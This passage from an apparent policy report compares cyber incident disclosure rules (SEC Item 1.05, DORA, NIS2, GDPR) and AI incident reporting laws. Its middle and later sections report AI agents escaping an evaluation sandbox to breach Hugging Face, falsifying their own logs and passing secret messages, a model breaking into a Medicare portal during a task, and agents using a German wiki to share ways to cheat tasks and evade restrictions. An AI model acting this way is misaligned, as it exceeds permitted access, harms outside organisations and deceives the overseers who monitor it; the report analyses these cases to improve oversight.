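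The May 2026 figures need more caution, because they are second-hand and imply that only three new companies used Item 1.05 in the 15 months after February 2025. Either mandatory filings nearly stopped or the tracker's method changed. The direction is the same in all the counts. Dolphin and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the cyber incident filings made after the rule took effect came under other items, mainly Item 8.01. When a stronger model checked a sample of their labels across all types of event, it marked about 73% as correct.

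A rough estimate from their figures is that cyber incident filings fell from about seven a month before the rule to about five after it, although a rise in ransomware should have pushed the number up. If the 48 Item 1.05 filings were a third of the total after the rule, that total was about 145 in two and a half years, which leaves about 165 for the two years before. The estimate depends on a rounded fraction and imperfect labels, but it is consistent with Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025), which concluded that there were far fewer new filings than the growing risk of attacks would suggest.

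None of these totals covers everything companies tell investors. The law firm Hunton noted that some companies describe incidents only in their quarterly or annual reports, so a count of Form 8-K filings misses them.

### Correct labels or avoided decisions

Companies may have moved to Item 8.01 because they learned to label incidents correctly. Debevoise's figures fit that explanation. Two of the 17 companies that used Item 1.05 before the statement named a material impact in their first filing, compared with five of the nine that used it afterwards. Greenberg Traurig found the same change using a narrower test. Six of its 15 Item 1.05 filers specified a material impact on their finances, and no company had done so before April 2024. Investors therefore have better reason to take an Item 1.05 filing seriously today than they did in early 2024.

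The same shift could also mean that companies are avoiding the formal determination of materiality. A filing under Item 8.01 shows publicly that a company did not hide an incident, but does not commit it to calling the incident material. *Cybersecurity Incidents* gives the example of Stryker, a maker of medical devices. On 11 March 2026 Stryker disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 and said it had not yet determined whether a material impact was likely. The next day it published an update on the disruption to its operations under a third item, which companies use for general announcements to investors, and it never filed under Item 1.05.

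Stryker may have investigated and concluded in good faith that the incident was immaterial. Companies do not have to announce that conclusion, so a company that decides an incident is immaterial can leave the same public record as one that never decides. We therefore cannot tell from the filings which Stryker did. Upbound Group, by contrast, wrote in a 2026 Item 8.01 filing that its incidents were "not material" on the facts it had, and promised to reassess.

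Few companies that disclose an incident voluntarily later file under Item 1.05. Debevoise found three that had done so by early 2025, and ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that five had filed under both items by May 2026. One of the three Debevoise found said in its Item 1.05 filing that the incident had no material effect on its finances, but listed lawsuits, customer behaviour and regulatory scrutiny as continuing risks. The low rate of second filings could mean that most voluntary disclosures concerned minor incidents, or that companies were putting off the decision on materiality.

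Measures of harm that the company does not control would be better evidence. If companies label honestly, incidents under Item 8.01 should lead to smaller falls in share price, fewer victims in state breach notices and lower costs in later financial statements than incidents under Item 1.05. If the two groups look alike, avoidance is the better explanation. The SEC could also ask a sample of Item 8.01 filers when they made their determination and on what grounds. A rule requiring every Item 8.01 filer to publish the outcome of its determination in one sentence would make much of this analysis unnecessary.

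### Attacks that companies withheld

The filings don't cover incidents that companies kept to themselves. Three accounting researchers, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, studied some of these and summarised their work in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). They took attacks on American public companies between 2010 and 2015 from two databases and looked at who revealed each one. Sometimes the company announced the attack. In other cases customers noticed the theft of their data, or the hackers published it.

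The sample contained 276 incidents at 156 companies. The researchers classed 47 as withheld attacks, meaning that the company had known of the attack for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then exposed it. Companies disclosed another 143 incidents before outsiders found them or at the same time. In the remaining 86 cases, the company either called the incident immaterial after it came to light or did not respond to the reports.

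Share prices fell much further when outsiders exposed an attack:

| | Fall in the three days after the news | Fall in the month after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that companies disclosed | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Attacks that companies withheld | 1.5% | 3.56% |

Amir, Levi and Livne concluded that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones. They then used the price falls to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before a manager will disclose. A manager who discloses an attack accepts the whole fall in share price that it causes. If the manager stays silent, investors mark the shares down only for the chance that the company is hiding something. The manager should therefore disclose an attack only if doing so would lower the share price less than staying silent.

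At the break-even point, the loss from disclosing equals the probability that investors assign to a hidden attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. The researchers put that average loss at 3.56%, the monthly fall for hidden attacks. They could not observe the break-even loss directly, but if disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the break-even point, that point is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 implies that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened.

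The 40% estimate is uncertain. Part of the fall in share price after an exposed attack may be a penalty for the concealment. If so, the attacks themselves lowered share prices by less than 3.56%, and the true probability is higher than 40%. Large attacks are also easier for outsiders to notice, so the 47 that became known may have been worse than those that never did. Two other measures provide weak evidence that withheld attacks were more severe. On a severity index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies in the two groups had published an estimate, and the difference could be due to chance.

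The main finding, whatever the exact percentage, is that companies under less scrutiny were more likely to withhold news of attacks. Withholding companies had about ten analysts following them on average, compared with 14 for disclosing companies, and had weaker corporate governance. Companies that explained their silence usually said that the attack was immaterial, but the researchers thought the real reason was probably fear of the lawsuits that almost always follow a disclosure.

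In the companies' favour, the 86 "immaterial" attacks were milder than the disclosed ones by all three measures of severity. So the label was broadly accurate when outsiders already knew of the attack and could challenge it. The study covers the years before Item 1.05, when companies had only general guidance, and nobody has shown that the new rule ended the withholding of serious attacks.

### Thresholds with numbers in them

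European regulators have tried to leave companies less to decide. The EU's detailed rules under DORA, its law on the digital resilience of financial firms, set numerical tests for a "major" incident. The incident must affect critical services, and it must also meet at least two of a list of thresholds, which include:

- more than 10% of the clients who use the affected service, or more than 100,000 clients
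- more than 10% of the average daily number or value of transactions
- more than 24 hours in duration, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical function
- effects in two or more member states
- costs and losses above €100,000

A malicious intrusion into a critical service that could lead to a loss of data qualifies without meeting any other threshold.

An EU implementing regulation similarly defines significant incidents under NIS2 for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and social networks. For these companies, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Each type of business also has its own tests. For example, a cloud provider must report an incident if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Companies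 in other NIS2 sectors, such as energy and health, still rely on the directive's general wording about severe disruption and considerable damage, unless national rules add detail.

Suppose a bank's payment service goes down for three hours and 12% of the clients who use it cannot pay their bills. Under DORA the incident is major because it meets the thresholds for clients affected and downtime, even if the bank loses little money. A listed American bank could reasonably decide that the same outage would not matter to investors.

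Numerical thresholds still require judgement. In the first hours of an incident, a bank has to estimate how many clients are affected and what the costs will be, and if it wants to stay below €100,000 it can choose an optimistic estimate. But a supervisor can later check that estimate against server logs and invoices, which is much easier than proving that a board misjudged what a reasonable investor would think.

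The closest evidence on whether clear reporting duties change behaviour comes from insider trading. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it where state law clearly required them to report it. Where managers had more discretion over disclosure, they tended to trade on what they were withholding. The study measured trading, not the number of reports, and American state law differs greatly from DORA, but the findings suggest that managers take advantage of unclear thresholds.

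SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also sets numerical thresholds, but they are so high, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, that most reported incidents would be disasters the public already knew about.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident at OpenAI between June and July 2026 tested the California law. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a test environment without internet access. AI agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but it had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

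Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without saying who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and when the public broadcaster KQED reported on it, nobody outside the companies knew whether the agents had taken customer or partner data (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The news site Mission Local later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

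Nobody was hurt in the breach, and the known financial damage was small. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share.

Three of the four categories do not apply because the breach did not cause the harm they require. The first covers access to a model's weights, and the breach involved neither an injury nor any known theft of OpenAI's weights. The loss-of-control category fits the events much better, since the agents left the environment OpenAI had built to contain them, but it also requires death or injury.

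The category for a catastrophic risk that materialises is harder to apply. The statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the dangers, and 700 agents had just carried one out. Arnold and Llerena read the category as requiring harm on the scale set by the statute. But the text does not rule out that a smaller harm of the same type would be enough, in which case OpenAI would have had to consider this category seriously.

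That leaves deception, which has three parts, and Arnold and Llerena found each of them uncertain:

- **Did the agents use deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring?** They bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
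- **Did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?** The breach began in an evaluation, and KQED took the view that the law excludes such tests. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.
- **Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena thought this part the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with little financial damage and no injuries is a long way from the mass harm that the statute describes.

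The narrower reading of the second part fits the statute better, because the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deception. The third part is more open than the small damage suggests, because the statutory test is what an incident demonstrates about risk, not how much harm it did. One could argue that a large group of agents attacking an outside company without instructions is strong evidence about the risk of unsupervised cyberattacks, or that it reveals little about whether such agents could cause a billion dollars of damage. The statute provides no method for choosing between these arguments.

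California's officials decided that the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the state's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The evidence of deception then became stronger. In late August, outside investigators, whom OpenAI had allowed to examine the breach, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs is close to a textbook example of deceiving a developer's monitoring. If the state had based its decision on the first part of the test, deception, it would have had good reason to reconsider, though it would still have had to assess catastrophic risk.

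Hugging Face published first, and OpenAI explained its part five days later. Whether Amir, Levi and Livne would have classed this as a withheld attack depends on when OpenAI learned what its agents had done. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that there was still an "open question" about what the company knew and when. The public heard about the breach because the agents happened to attack a company that noticed them and was willing to publish. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, outsiders would have had no reason to suspect an incident, and managers in the 2010–2015 study kept quiet under those conditions.

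### Near misses and internal use

California officials defended the narrow law. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state does not expect SB 53 to capture all of AI companies' security incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom's office said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED shortly after the breach that he still thought it was strong, though unfinished. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the two then worked together on one that Newsom would sign. Wiener later told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the breach.

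A reasonable argument for a high threshold is that an emergency agency that receives hundreds of trivial AI reports could miss the important one. Gerding had a similar worry, that immaterial incidents would dilute the value of Item 1.05, but the comparison is imperfect. He was thinking of investors who read public filings and might misunderstand them, while AI incident reports go in confidence to officials, who can sort them and ask questions. The reports are also very short, so an extra one takes a developer little effort.

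The case against the high threshold grew over the summer. Mission Local reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 covered none of these incidents either. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face breach they publicly called for strengthening SB 53.

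The Hugging Face breach was a near miss compared with the disasters that SB 53 describes. Arnold and Llerena argue that laws should collect information about such events before serious harm occurs, because governments would learn little they didn't already know from a law that covers only mass casualties and enormous losses. They also object to the structure of the deception test. Under the present law, developers have to file a report only once they know whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but they often cannot know that until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

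They would make the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, reportable even if nobody is hurt. Other events would be reportable if they are likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. These could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a developer's safety or security measures. Agencies could adjust the list by regulation as they learn which events matter. The two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and Representative Moran's, would do part of this.

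Arnold and Llerena particularly emphasize unreleased models. Developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable systems, and they may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, as OpenAI did in this evaluation. Rules that take effect only when a model goes on sale would not cover an incident of this kind. SB 53 does apply to unreleased models, but the regular summaries it requires cover the developer's assessments of risk from internal use and need not list what went wrong.

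Wider reporting could discourage developers from looking for problems. If a duty to report arises only when a risk assessment finds something, a developer can avoid the duty by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments and let developers combine and anonymise some reports. Most near misses do not need an emergency response, so developers could report them periodically. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could send a brief notice first and the details later.

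The wording of the trigger would still decide how much discretion developers keep. A developer could dispute whether an incident is "likely to change the public's understanding of risk" as easily as a company disputes materiality, even though the phrase describes a sensible aim for a regulator. Lawmakers could write a more concrete trigger, based on DORA's rule on malicious intrusions, that requires a report whenever a developer's model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission or leaves an environment that the developer built to contain it. Under either test, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach without deciding whether its agents had deceived anyone. The rule would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent opening one misconfigured web page, so regulators would need to set a minimum size or let developers list small incidents together.

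## How quickly firms report, and how they delay

A 72-hour reporting rule can give a firm anywhere from three days to several months to report an incident, depending on whether the 72 hours start when the incident occurs, when the firm discovers it, or when the firm decides it is serious enough to report.

### Where the deadline starts

Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on 1 March. A security analyst notices on 1 April, and the company's lawyers decide on 20 April that the law requires a report.

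| The 72 hours run from | Report due | How the company could gain time |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 4 March | Claim that the intrusion began later than it did |
| Discovery | 4 April | Search less hard for intruders, or state a later discovery date |
| The company's determination | 23 April | Take longer to decide |

If the deadline ran from when an incident occurred, this company would have broken the law four weeks before it knew about the intruder. That would happen often, since companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach in the 2021 figures that the SEC cited. Such a deadline suits only events that a firm cannot fail to notice. CIRCIA sets one for ransom payments.

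Discovery is a fairer starting point, but it is seldom a single moment. An automated alert goes off, an analyst becomes suspicious, and colleagues confirm the intrusion a week later. The company can plausibly call any of these its discovery date. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, tried to settle the question in its GDPR guidelines. Under those guidelines, a firm is "aware" of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data, and it may investigate for a short period before reaching that point.

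Item 1.05 gives companies the most room to delay, because the SEC set no fixed limit on how long they may take to decide whether an incident is material. DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, requires a report within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after that, it has four hours from the classification to report. The 24-hour cap therefore still depends on DORA's numerical thresholds, which make it hard for a firm to justify changing a classification for convenience.

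The New York and Illinois AI laws start the reporting clock at "reasonable belief", a point between discovery and determination. An official can check the date a developer reached that point against its emails and logs, without proving what its managers had concluded.

### How fast companies file

V.F. Corporation, the clothing company that filed three days before the rule took effect, left a clear series of dates.

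| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | V.F. detects an intrusion, which disrupts its ability to fulfil orders |
| 15 December 2023 | V.F. files under Item 1.05, stating that it does not yet know the full scope, nature and impact |
| 5 January 2024 | SEC staff ask V.F. to describe which operations the attack affected and all its material impacts, including any on its reputation and its relations with vendors |
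| 18 January 2024 | V.F. files an amendment, which includes an estimate that the thieves took personal data on about 35.5 million customers |

V.F. told investors about the attack within two days and gave a fuller account in an amendment after 36 days. The four-day limit cannot explain the speed of the first filing, since V.F. had not said that the attack was material. The amendment came 13 days after the staff's letter and, as Debevoise noted, identified no further material impacts.

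Other early filers were nearly as fast. By Debevoise's count, the first eleven companies filed an average of 5.45 business days after detecting an incident, and eight of them filed within four. The SEC had expected companies to take longer to assess the financial damage before judging an incident material.

By February 2025, 26 companies had filed. The average time from detection to filing had risen to 7.88 business days and the median was 4.5, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (Ervine, 2025), which summarizes Debevoise's later figures. Those figures imply that the 15 newer filers averaged about 9.7 business days, and that no more than about four of them filed within four days. AT&T may account for much of the increase. It waited 57 business days with the government's permission, and if Debevoise counted that wait in full, the other 14 averaged a little over six. Very fast filings became less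 common whether or not AT&T's wait is counted, as one would expect once companies stopped using Item 1.05 for incidents whose materiality they had not yet judged.

AT&T's case also shows how the national security delay works. According to its filing, the company learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June. AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim, and wrote that it understood the authorities had caught at least one person. Peirce had doubted that companies could get approval in time, but AT&T, a large company already working with the FBI, did. It is harder to establish how many others have, because the rule does not require a company to mention the delay when it files, so a count based on filings could miss some.

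The law firm Paul Hastings found similar speed in a different sample. Of 75 disclosures by 48 companies between 18 December 2023 and 31 October 2024, 78% came within eight days of discovery, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hack Disclosures Surged in 2024 After SEC’s Rule, Report Says* (2024). Paul Hastings also reported a 60% increase in disclosures, from 30 incidents in the same period of 2023, whereas the machine-labelled filings that Dolphin and colleagues collected suggest a fall. Both sources imply roughly five disclosures a month after the rule took effect, but they differ on the period before it, when cyber incidents had no item of their own and were harder to count.

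Fast filing after the rule does not prove that the rule caused it. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (Bell, 2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, compares breach disclosures on Form 8-K with those made through other channels, and disclosures before the rule with those after it. Companies that used Form 8-K disclosed breaches sooner after discovering them than companies that used other channels. After the rule took effect, companies were more likely to file the form and, as a result, disclosed breaches much faster. Bell also found that the first filings after the rule were shorter and less specific, but companies were more likely to discuss materiality in them and to file again later.

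The improvement therefore seems to come largely from some companies now filing with the SEC when they would once have let investors find out from a state breach notice. Ransomware may also have contributed, because an attack that stops a company from shipping orders is hard to keep quiet. The improvement mainly benefits investors. Customers whose data was stolen still have to wait for a letter under state law, which can arrive weeks after the SEC filing.

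### Discovery dates that may be false

Most of these intervals start from a discovery date that the company supplied, and a company that can choose that date can meet any deadline counted from it.

Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, looked for signs that some companies do this. They examined disclosures made under state breach notification laws, covering 250 material incidents from 2010 to 2021 for which companies had stated a discovery date. They used share sales by company insiders as a clue, because outsiders cannot see when a company really discovered an intrusion. If managers did not know about a breach until the stated discovery date, their selling before that date should look normal.

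Insider sales rose sharply between ten days and one day before the stated date, then returned to normal. Extra sales preceded about 60 of the 250 incidents (24%) and averaged about $1 million.

Insiders sell shares for many reasons, such as buying a house, so Lin and She paired each attacked company with a similar one in the same industry that had never had a cyber incident. They compared how insider sales changed at the two companies over the 45 trading days on either side of the stated discovery date. Suppose insiders at an attacked company usually sell $200,000 of shares in ten days but sell $500,000 in the ten days before the stated date, while sales at its matched company rise from $200,000 to $250,000. Subtracting the matched company's $50,000 increase from the attacked company's $300,000 increase leaves $250,000, which Lin and She would attribute to something particular to the attacked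 company. In the real data, sales outside insiders' usual routine were significantly higher at the attacked companies. By selling when they did, the insiders avoided a 4.8% loss over the following 180 days.

Other findings suggest that companies may change the date to gain time for repairs. Companies with suspicious dates tended to report to state attorneys general near the deadline, and they described their repairs in more detail. Suspicious dates were more common when the incident was severe or the company faced a deadline, and less common when internal controls were strong or the risk of lawsuits was high. For example, a company that finds an intruder on 1 March and has 30 days to report must do so by 31 March. If it gives its discovery date as 11 March, it can report on 10 April and appear to be on time, with more of the repairs finished.

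The evidence is indirect, and Lin and She describe it as "suggestive" in the abstract of *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*. An executive might hear about an unexplained alert and sell shares before investigators confirm an intrusion. That could be illegal insider trading even if the company honestly dated its discovery to the confirmation. Executives at a company in trouble for other reasons may also sell before its shares fall, and such companies may neglect security and suffer more attacks. Comparison with matched companies controls for industry conditions much better than for problems at a single firm. The sums are also small for an executive to risk prosecution over, since a 4.8% loss on $1 million of shares is $48,000.

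The share of companies that falsified a date could be higher or lower than 24%. Some of the 60 incidents would have followed unusual sales by chance, and the test misses any company whose managers knew early but did not trade.

The dates are better for attacks that companies withheld until outsiders exposed them, because Amir and colleagues knew when managers had learned of these attacks. They compared insider trading in the 30 days after that date with the month before and found a significant change. Insiders at these companies sold more as the attack's exposure approached, while trading at companies that disclosed their attacks stayed close to normal. This makes Lin and She's interpretation more plausible, because insiders who know of a hidden attack do sell.

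Disclosure laws may give managers a reason to sell shares, since the news has to come out eventually. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that insiders made larger profits from selling after their states began to require breach disclosure, although they profited less where the laws were stricter. The study attributes these profits to managers protecting their own wealth when the authorities enforce disclosure weakly.

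### Announcing on a busy news day

A company that dates its discovery honestly can still choose when to announce the breach within the permitted period. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, examined announcements in the United States between 2008 and 2018. They used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy each day was for business news, and found signs that companies timed announcements for busy days. Share prices fell less after announcements on those days, according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2022). INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* reported that this timing was most common for severe breaches and those involving health data, financial data or login details.

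In *When A Busy News Day May Benefit A Business* (Corzo, 2023), Schuetz gave the example of Facebook announcing data breaches during the Senate's confirmation hearings for Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. The example is weak because Facebook had little freedom to pick a day. It discovered its largest breach of that period on 25 September 2018 and announced it on 28 September, and the GDPR already required it to notify a regulator within 72 hours. The pattern across ten years of announcements is better evidence, though some of it could be innocent. Busy days for business news cluster in the weeks when companies publish their quarterly results, and a company might disclose a breach then for convenience.

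Foerderer recommends cutting a 30-day deadline to three days. A company with 30 days can choose from about 21 weekdays and knows which hearings and elections are coming, while a company with three days has almost no choice. Companies filing under Item 1.05 can influence when they disclose by choosing when to determine that an incident is material.

### Late reports under the GDPR

A firm that misses the GDPR's 72-hour limit must explain why. The UK kept the limit after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, publishes a dataset that sorts reported incidents by how long organisations took to report them, from under 24 hours to more than a week. Researchers can use it to compare how promptly hospitals and retailers report, for instance. But organisations supply the date they became aware of an incident, so a late report can appear punctual if the firm misstated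 that date.

A regulator can investigate a firm to check when it learned of a breach. The Dutch data protection authority found that Booking.com, the travel website, had learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' details through hotels' accounts. It reported the breach on 7 February, 22 days late.

An Irish decision on Twitter addressed whose knowledge inside a company starts the reporting deadline. On 26 December 2018, an outside researcher reported a bug that had made some users' private posts public. By 3 January, lawyers at Twitter's American parent company had concluded that it should be treated as a possible data breach. The Irish subsidiary was legally responsible for European users, but its data protection officer did not hear until 7 January because staff had not followed the internal procedure. The subsidiary notified the regulator the next day and argued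 that it was on time. The regulator ruled that the notification was late because the subsidiary should have known by 3 January.

AI developers could face the same dispute. A safety researcher may notice an agent misbehaving weeks before anyone tells the legal department. If the reporting period started only when the legal department found out, developers with poor internal communication would have more time to report.

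### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and ran commands there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). Its review also identified activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, some of it involving only public data.

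Emails and text messages tabled in parliament provide the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out in Australian time.

| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody at OpenAI had documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread at Services Australia |
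| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia knew, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies did not |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September and acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better.

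A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the first period, before OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review earlier activity, which required searching records of billions of runs. A law could require such a search whenever a developer finds that one of its agents has entered an outside system. Without that requirement, a developer that searches less will find fewer incidents to report.

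A deadline could have changed only the next 29 days. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 15 August, and California's 15-day rule would have required one by 27 August. But the breach would probably have fallen outside both laws because nobody was hurt. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In effect, it counted from the end of its investigation, which is even later than counting from when a firm determines that an incident is reportable.

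The extra time did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. In a statement published 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI used "credentials" in two different senses, its notice to Services Australia was late and also wrong on a point the agency needed to know to secure the portal.

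There was further delay because OpenAI wrote to an inbox that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They treated the message as a report of a possible vulnerability and spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. A reporting deadline is of limited use unless the law also names a recipient who will recognise the report and act on it at any hour.

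### The German website

In May 2026, OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. In more than 15,000 edits, they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed it on 4 September.

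Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had already known about the wiki incident for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to research it had not seen, and denied a separate allegation that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It confirmed the incident within a day and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). If Reuters' sources are right, the episode would count as a withheld attack under Amir, Levi and Livne's definition.

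OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, but Constantin points out that a wiki full of messages between agents does not fit neatly into the Code's categories. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report, a spokesperson said on 7 September in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI sent it in August, which would suggest that the confidential system worked as intended, or after Reuters published, which would suggest that it took press coverage to get the company to report.

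Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that, in a separate incident known as RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the EU's AI Office but had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv noted that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be before the reporting duty applies, and a developer in doubt has no fixed deadline because the AI Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay".

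OpenAI published its promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that cases ready to disclose should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating a complex case, but it may have to withhold details because of security and legal obligations.

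The six- and 12-day limits are short by the standards of state breach laws, but they apply mainly to misbehaviour inside OpenAI. The incidents at Hugging Face, Services Australia and DseWiki would probably all have gone on the slower track, even though outsiders most needed a warning in those cases. OpenAI also released six incident reports that day, the earliest about an event from the previous October. The framework is voluntary, so a missed deadline carries no legal penalty.

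### A short notice, then a full report

A two-stage report would have helped most in the Medicare case. Without waiting to finish its investigation, OpenAI could have told Services Australia by 15 August that one of its models had run commands through the portal's public reporting interface on 19 June, and given a phone number for its security team. The agency could then have begun securing the portal almost four weeks earlier.

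A short first notice also weakens companies' motive for misstating when they discovered an incident. Lin and She's findings suggest that companies misstate the date to gain time for repairs. They have less reason to do this if the first notice need not describe any repairs and goes only to the regulator and the affected organisation. A short notice does not solve the problem of companies that hope nobody will ever find out about the incident.

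Early notices contain mistakes. One of the first eleven companies to file under Item 1.05 blamed hackers working for a foreign state, then amended its filing to blame a criminal group. Half of the 26 companies in a later count by Debevoise filed amendments. Debevoise advised companies not to rush disclosure in the "fog of war", which is good advice for a public filing because investors may trade on an error before the company corrects it. An error in a confidential notice usually takes the recipient only a few hours to check. The law should let a developer correct or withdraw such a notice without penalty, or its lawyers will want to wait until every fact is certain.

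The greater danger is that the full report never arrives. V.F. filed its amendment only after SEC staff wrote to the company, and under the three American AI laws a developer "may" amend its report. The EU's Code requires a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, but the developer is well placed to define when that is. The Code also calls for updates every four weeks, which limit the damage from a late final report.

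A better rule would count the second deadline from the first notice. The developer would have 72 hours to send that notice after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and perhaps 30 days after sending it to submit the full report. The developer could explain which questions remained open but could not dispute the due date, because the regulator would have the first notice on file.

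The full report should give separate dates for the start of the incident, the first alert, a responsible employee's conclusion that the incident was reportable, and the first message to the affected organisation. A regulator could then tell whether poor monitoring or slow decisions caused a delay, which a single discovery date would not show, and could check each date against logs and emails. Developers would need to store those logs where their agents cannot alter them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own logs.

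## What the reports say and leave out

Most Item 1.05 filings in the rule's first year did not identify a material impact. It is harder to establish how many of those filings were vague, because researchers counted different documents and used different tests.

### Counting vague filings

The most quoted figures come from BreachRx, which sells incident response software. It reviewed 71 filings that 47 companies made in the rule's first eleven months. Only 12 of the filings (16.9%) gave specific details of a material impact, according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later*. BreachRx also found that 52% contained only generic wording that would fit almost any incident.

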